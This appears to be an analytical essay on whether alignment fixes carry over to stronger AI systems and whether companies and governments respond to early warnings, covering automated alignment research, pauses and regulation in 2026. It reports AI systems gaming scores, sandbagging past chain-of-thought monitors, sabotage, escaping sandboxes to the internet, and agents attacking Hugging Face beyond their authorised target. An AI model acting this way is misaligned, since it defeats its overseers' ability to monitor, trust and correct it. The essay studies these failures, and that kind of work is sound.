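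In a late 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Rohin Shah suggested that AI assistants could help with alignment research by describing the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewriting the network as readable computer code, or searching for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky thought that people often failed to distinguish between very different kinds of AI help with alignment. In his view, an assistant that reviews the literature is safe but makes little difference, while an AI that could explain how to build a safe superintelligence would be powerful enough to kill everyone. He placed Shah's suggestions between these and expected them to fall short, because better tools might show developers that a system was planning to kill people without giving them any way to change the system. Shah replied that developers could train the system on the inputs the assistants had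 found to cause bad behavior.

Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether good behaviour would extend from safe, easily checked tasks to the far more powerful tasks that people would eventually need AI to do. Shah saw no particular reason to expect success but no strong reason to expect failure. He pointed out that a robot trained to drive only blue cars will not necessarily be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky accepted that AI can sometimes generalise to very different situations, but he claimed that skill at achieving goals would carry over and willingness to accept correction would not.

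Shah also argued that imperfect methods can be valuable if they raise the level of intelligence at which a failure becomes fatal, because people would then have longer to use AI safely. This hope is more modest than solving alignment once on a weak system and relying on that solution forever, and it is easier to reconcile with fixes that gradually stop working.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

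By 2026 researchers could test some of these ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth).

For each failure, five copies of the automated researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip for each attempt. They could see each other's results but were not allowed to imitate a stronger model's answers or use test data. Three to five benchmarks measured progress on each failure, according to the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

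share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

If the best score is 100%, a model that improves from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another, the geometric mean is 16%, while the ordinary average is 34%.

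The leading method for every failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and most of them also appeared in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. Even the successful methods left much of some problems unsolved. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the standard setup closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

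Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. On all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the automated methods, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each automated figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

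In another experiment, a weaker model helped align a stronger one, which is closer to the situation gradualists have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

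This is encouraging evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, but the two systems were close in capability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158, a gap of about seven weeks at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve performance on the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success.

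In the work on the ten failures, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the methods they reported involved cheating. They warned that an automated researcher more focused on high scores might be harder to catch. They had not tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the automated researchers could not work on failures that had no benchmark. The results support Shah's hope for AI assistance, but mainly for failures that people already know how to measure.

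### Better behaviour, less readable reasoning

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely deployed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did.

OpenAI had also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The test drew on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and Astra never did.

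A 0% result does not rule out a low failure rate. If a test had 300 cases, for example, zero failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. The card warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as one limit on what the results show.

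Astra's improvement shows that a more capable model can behave better than a weaker one, but OpenAI had changed Astra's training at several stages, so it doesn't show that the old methods carried over unchanged. Progress had also been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond users' intentions in coding tasks, although it rarely did so.

There is better evidence of generalisation in Astra's resistance to outside attacks. It withstood automated attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, including some quite different from those it had trained against. In a test of instructions hidden in documents or other outside material, Astra's defences succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, an 18-fold reduction in failures. But these results concern resistance to outsiders' instructions, which is a different problem from having the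 right goals.

Meanwhile, an important check on Astra's behaviour had become less effective. Many models write out a chain of thought, text in which they reason before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, monitors failed to notice when Astra deliberately underperformed, and they sometimes missed sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages in ordinary text. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of its abilities than of its inclinations.

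Six months earlier, the evidence had been reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Can't Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study in which 13 models, tested on more than 13,000 tasks, could not reliably follow even simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The news site Forkast reports that a measure of this kind of control rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. If the measures are comparable, a safety-relevant limitation that held across many models in March had largely disappeared by September.

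Part of the concern was about Astra's design, which lets its network process information repeatedly without writing out the intermediate steps. Forkast links this to the model's less readable reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that called monitoring models' reasoning valuable but "fragile".

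Astra therefore behaved better in tests, while its developers had less information about why. Its goals may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising what evaluators want. Soares expected alignment scores to rise before a sharp left turn, but people who think alignment methods are working would also expect them to rise, so the scores alone can't show which view is right.

### What would show that fixes carry over

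In a more informative experiment, researchers would develop the method on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to later ones, each time comparing the result with the same model trained without it. Suppose the method removes 90% of a failure in the original generation. If it removes 88% and 87% in the next two, it seems to still work on newer models. If it removes only 70% and 40%, it is becoming less effective, even if newer models fail less often for other reasons.

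The models should also differ greatly in ability. Sonnet 5 and the early version of Opus 4.8 are only two points apart, while GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months apart, differ by 17. It would be much stronger evidence if a method developed on models like GPT-5 still worked on models like Astra.

Researchers could test whether weaker systems show the same failures as stronger ones by trying to predict the failures of a new generation before anyone trains it. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to make these predictions from information about earlier generations. If the predictions repeatedly missed serious failures, researchers would have less reason to think that studying current systems prepares them for later ones.

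Good behaviour also has to last once a system could gain by abandoning it. Christiano's laboratory demonstration could test this. If systems trained without the method overcame a weak overseer as soon as they could, while systems trained with it kept cooperating, that would be evidence against the sharp left turn. The evidence would be more convincing if the training still worked after the systems had learned many other tasks, and if researchers could confirm the result without relying on the systems' written reasoning.

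Chen and colleagues note that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, which makes experiments slow. Five automated researchers tried about 150 methods for each failure in roughly two days. If each trial took two days, the same five would need two months for that search, and an ability that doubled every four months would grow by about 40% in that time.

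## Whether institutions act on early warnings

An alignment method that carries over to stronger systems prevents nothing until developers use it. Barnett's argument likewise assumes that somebody acts on small failures in time. A successful response has five steps:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Investigators trace it to its cause.
3. People with the power to act judge it serious.
4. They choose a measure that works.
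5. Everyone whose conduct matters follows it.

Gradual progress helps people most with noticing problems. It helps less with tracing their causes, as the long argument over the harms of social media shows. People can also misjudge how serious a problem is because they are good at stopping small failures, which is why Christiano feared that no medium-sized warning might ever come. Finding a safety measure that works depends largely on technical research. Getting everyone to follow it depends on incentives, which competition can make very bad.

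### How competition breaks the last step

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and both are approaching a capability level at which their systems become dangerous. A sees a warning and pauses, but B carries on.

| Length of A's pause | Delay before anyone reaches the dangerous level | A's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months ahead |
| 3 months | 3 months | level with B |
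| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months behind |

A's pause can't delay the danger by more than A's lead of three months. If A pauses for longer, B reaches the dangerous capability first, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If both developers pause for six months, they delay the danger by the full six months. The example leaves out two benefits of pausing alone. A can use the time to make its own systems safer, and B may slow down if it has been copying A. Even so, A's losses keep growing after the third month, when its pause no longer adds any delay.

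Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal rules it follows on severe risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That may be sensible for one company acting alone. But if several companies adopt the same rule and are nearly level, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause in response to a warning, however alarming.

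A government can solve the problem for the companies in its territory by binding them all at once, but countries face the same problem with one another.

### The argument from Covid

For years, people who debated how institutions would respond to AI had to rely on responses to other dangers, such as Covid. Christiano's 2018 essay predicted that extremely powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the world was, in a sense, alarmed about Covid too, and still wasn't taking the measures it needed. He said that the US medicines regulator was keeping to its leisurely pace, and that rich countries had most of their vaccines but nobody was scrambling to build more factories. He thought politicians were not even discussing the steps that anyone who took the pandemic seriously would have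 taken immediately, and that a better-run world would have built the vaccine factories before the pandemic began.

Yudkowsky expected people to handle a visible AI problem no better. He thought that even if the early signs alarmed some operators instead of reassuring them, and those operators stopped to try to align the system, they would fail. If they then held back, he expected somebody else to go ahead.

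Sammy Martin drew a more hopeful lesson in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), where "X-risks" means existential risks. He agreed that governments had prepared badly and moved slowly, but he was surprised by how strongly governments and individuals reacted once the danger was close. On 1 March 2020, Wei Dai had predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, later put the chance of more than 80 million deaths at 1%. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. Martin granted that early data had exaggerated how many patients would need hospital treatment, but he didn't think this could explain the mistaken forecasts of how far the virus would spread.

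He named the reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a joke in one of Terry Pratchett's Discworld novels that means "we who are about to die don't want to". It is strong but short-lived, and involves little planning. In the United States, people seemed to stay at home when cases rose and go out again when cases fell. As a result R, the average number of people each infected person infects, hovered around 1, instead of the 3 or 4 it would have been without any response. Governments that added some planning did better. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8.

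Martin observed that the same reaction would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R of 1.5 to 2, and would clearly have been too weak against one with an R of 8. To see why, suppose the reaction divides R by 3.5 and the outbreak starts with 1,000 cases:

| R without the reaction | R with the reaction | New cases in the tenth round of infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | about 4 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1,000 |
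| 8 | 2.3 | about 4 million |

People try equally hard in every row, but whether they succeed depends on how fast the danger grows. A late reaction to AI might therefore be enough in a slower takeoff and useless in a faster one, even if both are continuous.

Martin imagined the effect in a takeoff lasting a couple of years. In his scenario, the warning signs get slightly worse each day, most people ignore the safety researchers, and nobody learns from small disasters. Then attitudes change abruptly for no obvious reason, and governments restrict or ban AI development just before the crisis, or possibly just too late. He concluded that even a little warning might help much more than the record of poor preparation suggests.

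One reader doubted that this would carry over to AI, because people who isolated themselves during the pandemic were also protecting themselves. A developer that pauses bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors. Governments have a stronger motive. Martin quoted Will MacAskill's argument that the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if it counted only the benefit to its own citizens. One per cent of 300 million people is 3 million lives, which at $10 million each come to $30 trillion. No company could hope to earn that by being careful, so the argument supports government action more than it supports trust in developers.

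A later commenter thought a burst of panic might come when AI needed only 10 to 100 times more computing power to become superintelligent. Better algorithms could then make up for a ban on larger computers, so the commenter expected restrictions to hold for several years at most. In a separate online discussion, one participant compared a takeoff lasting months to the months after Covid appeared, and a slower takeoff to the years before 2020, when governments had seen several epidemics and heard experts warn of the next one but still weren't ready. On that comparison, Martin's evidence applies to the end of a gradual takeoff, and the earlier years look much less encouraging.

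Another participant in that discussion expected institutions to do better than they had with Covid. The participant thought countries could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible, and therefore put the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80% and probably below 50%, which still allows for a large risk.

Yudkowsky and Martin disagreed more about which facts mattered than about the facts themselves. Both thought the planning was poor. The measures that worked in 2020, such as staying at home, were also ones that people already understood and could take themselves, and there may be no equivalent for AI.

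### Incompetence without a brilliant adversary

In Christiano's 2021 story, people have competent institutions and lose anyway. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argued that researchers should pay more attention to scenarios in which people respond incompetently. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Kendiukhov thought most takeover stories needed an extraordinarily capable AI because they assumed that people would defend themselves reasonably well. If people are careless enough, an AI slightly above human level might be able to take over.

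In Kendiukhov's main example, moderately superhuman systems and human sympathisers work together on a dangerous virus, slowly and partly in public. Some people notice and object, but they have no power, and those who do are busy or think the concern is exaggerated. He also imagines an official who orders a company to turn off its safety filter because it hurts industrial competitiveness, and a company that leaves out an alignment technique because it would add 2% to costs. In each case, someone already knows about the danger or the remedy, but the response still fails.

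He supported this with real blunders. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed the reward signal in training, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human graders had marked down. The team was asleep and found out when the training run had finished. The director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an AI agent to her email account and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. These cases are good evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence that people would ignore a serious warning, since somebody noticed each mistake and neither did much lasting harm.

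One reader replied that incompetence on this scale would probably disrupt AI development before it killed everyone, because developers need working chip factories, research laboratories and trustworthy software. The reader imagined an internet so full of scams, viruses and faulty code that people went back to paper, chip production mostly stopped, and nobody could continue large AI projects. Many possible disasters would do this much damage and still leave survivors. The reply is persuasive for a gradual breakdown, provided AI has not become able to improve itself. It is less persuasive for an engineered pandemic, which could spread before a chip shortage slowed its makers.

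Another reader hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. The person who replied, apparently Kendiukhov, was pessimistic about both institutions and technology, and expected institutions to fail at fairly easy problems before anyone reached the hard technical ones.

### The July 2026 incident

Kendiukhov published his essay in March 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

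METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scoring them.

The incident was the sort of warning gradualists had predicted. It was serious but recoverable, and it happened before AI systems could do anything much worse. The victim made it public quickly, but OpenAI didn't trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, a delay more than twice as long as the attack.

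Other warnings took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (reported by Anadolu Agency). The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

### The pauses

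OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

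This is evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevent restraint. Two leading rivals accepted some delay although no law required it, and Anthropic did so six months after dropping its pledge. But neither company stopped all its work, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity risk, though it limited access to the model's full hacking abilities.

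OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to a Reuters report in the Jakarta Post, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

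| What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | several weeks |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved |

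The September escape shows that whatever OpenAI had changed since July was not enough to keep its models off the internet. The escape was a much smaller failure than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI reacted within days. This is roughly what Barnett's plan to deal with failures as they arise looks like in practice. The first fix is incomplete, a second failure exposes the gap, and the developer tries again. The plan works as long as each failure is small enough to allow another attempt.

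OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of this on 23 October, when OpenAI said that it had tightened security and barred internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By then, OpenAI had been training under the new safeguards for three weeks. Blocking internet access addresses the immediate cause of the escape, but not why the models tried to escape.

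The pause also cost little progress. If AI capability doubles every four months, losing 11 days leaves a developer about 6% behind where it would have been, while losing six months would leave it behind by a factor of 2.8. A company that accepts the first loss might not accept the second, so the record of 2026 is weak evidence of what developers would do if a problem took half a year to fix.

OpenAI shifted effort towards safety. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how AI is changing the company's research, reports that the time researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with noticeably faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. Safety gained more hours than any other major research area. At the average rate over those months, the effort doubles about every ten months, whereas recent estimates suggest that AI's time horizon, the length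 of tasks it can complete, doubles about every four. Hours of work and task lengths measure different things, and one well-chosen project can be worth many careless ones, but human effort on safety is probably growing more slowly than the capabilities of the systems it has to keep up with.

The same update shows why stronger measures might meet resistance inside the company. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A rule that took the agents away during a dangerous period would therefore be a large loss for the people who had to follow it. The agents were also becoming more useful while the company was tightening its controls. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they could complete on their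 own rose from 23% to 46%.

By December OpenAI was widening access to its models again. In August it had planned to cut off Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, and that OpenAI would offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses. A commercial dispute between rivals is weak evidence about safety policy, but the wider access came within about ten weeks of OpenAI shelving another model in the same family because the model had exceeded its authority.

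### From voluntary promises to binding rules

The leaders of the main AI companies seemed to understand that restraint by one company has limited value. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers should pace the frontier and promised to match this commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

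Two companies adopted outside evaluators, who help people notice and trace failures. Coordinating the pace of AI development is much harder, because it works only if companies that see no need for it also take part.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press and *Forbes* describe it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Neither report mentions a limit on the pace of development. More of the industry has signed the accord than has endorsed Amodei's proposals, but no court can enforce it. CBS News reported that Trump had said a few days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" AI.

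Binding federal rules were a long way off. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation. On 23 and 24 September, members of both chambers introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop all work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills went to committee. Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

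A law like this would deal with the problem of one developer pausing alone, at least within the United States, because every large developer would have to stop together. Critics publicly argued, as one would expect from the table above, that a country that slows down may lose ground to others.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections changed the balance in Congress, with the Democrats winning at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That suggests public alarm can reach legislators, as Martin's argument requires, but many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills and local building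 projects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

Public alarm about AI may not lead to legislation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin notes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, but he expects the president to veto a strong AI bill.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
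|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | up to 31 |

Wiblin thinks the first hurdle can probably be cleared, but that the other two will be hard to clear at present levels of concern unless Congress weakens the rules so much that they do little good. Some smaller measures might win large majorities in both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring incidents to be reported to Congress. These would help people notice and trace failures, but would not make anybody stop.

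Congress could also require companies to protect their models better. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American companies. If so, rules for those companies would not cover everyone who has their technology.

Even organising the work may be difficult. Lau and colleagues describe a proposal for a special House committee on AI, which some incoming committee leaders opposed to protect their own jurisdictions. Such a dispute can cause delay even if everyone involved accepts that the danger is real.

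Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster now that Democrats have taken full control of six more of them. New York already has a law on advanced AI models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legal publisher Mondaq was reporting its final version in April, so the law is not evidence of a quick reaction to the July incident. In Europe, *The National Law Review* reports, an amendment to the EU's AI Act came into force on 27 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators had been working on the amendment well before the attack, but the timing shows how little an early warning affects a process already under way.

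Any common limit, whether voluntary or legal, also needs something to measure. In November OpenAI published figures on the progress of its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and proposed that all developers use the same measure, called perplexity. If a model gives probability *p* to each piece of text that actually comes next, then over *n* pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

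Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that assigns every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Altman said he hoped that developers could agree on common limits, and that discussing the measure could advance the aims of the White House accord. Publishing the figures had a downside for OpenAI, since competitors can now judge its progress more accurately.

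Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the proposal but saw two problems. One is that developers divide text into pieces differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, giving it the same total probability, with a natural logarithm of −200. The model that divides the passage into 100 pieces has a perplexity of e², or about 7.4, while the one that divides it into 80 has a perplexity of e^2.5, or about 12.2.

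The other problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz concluded that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.
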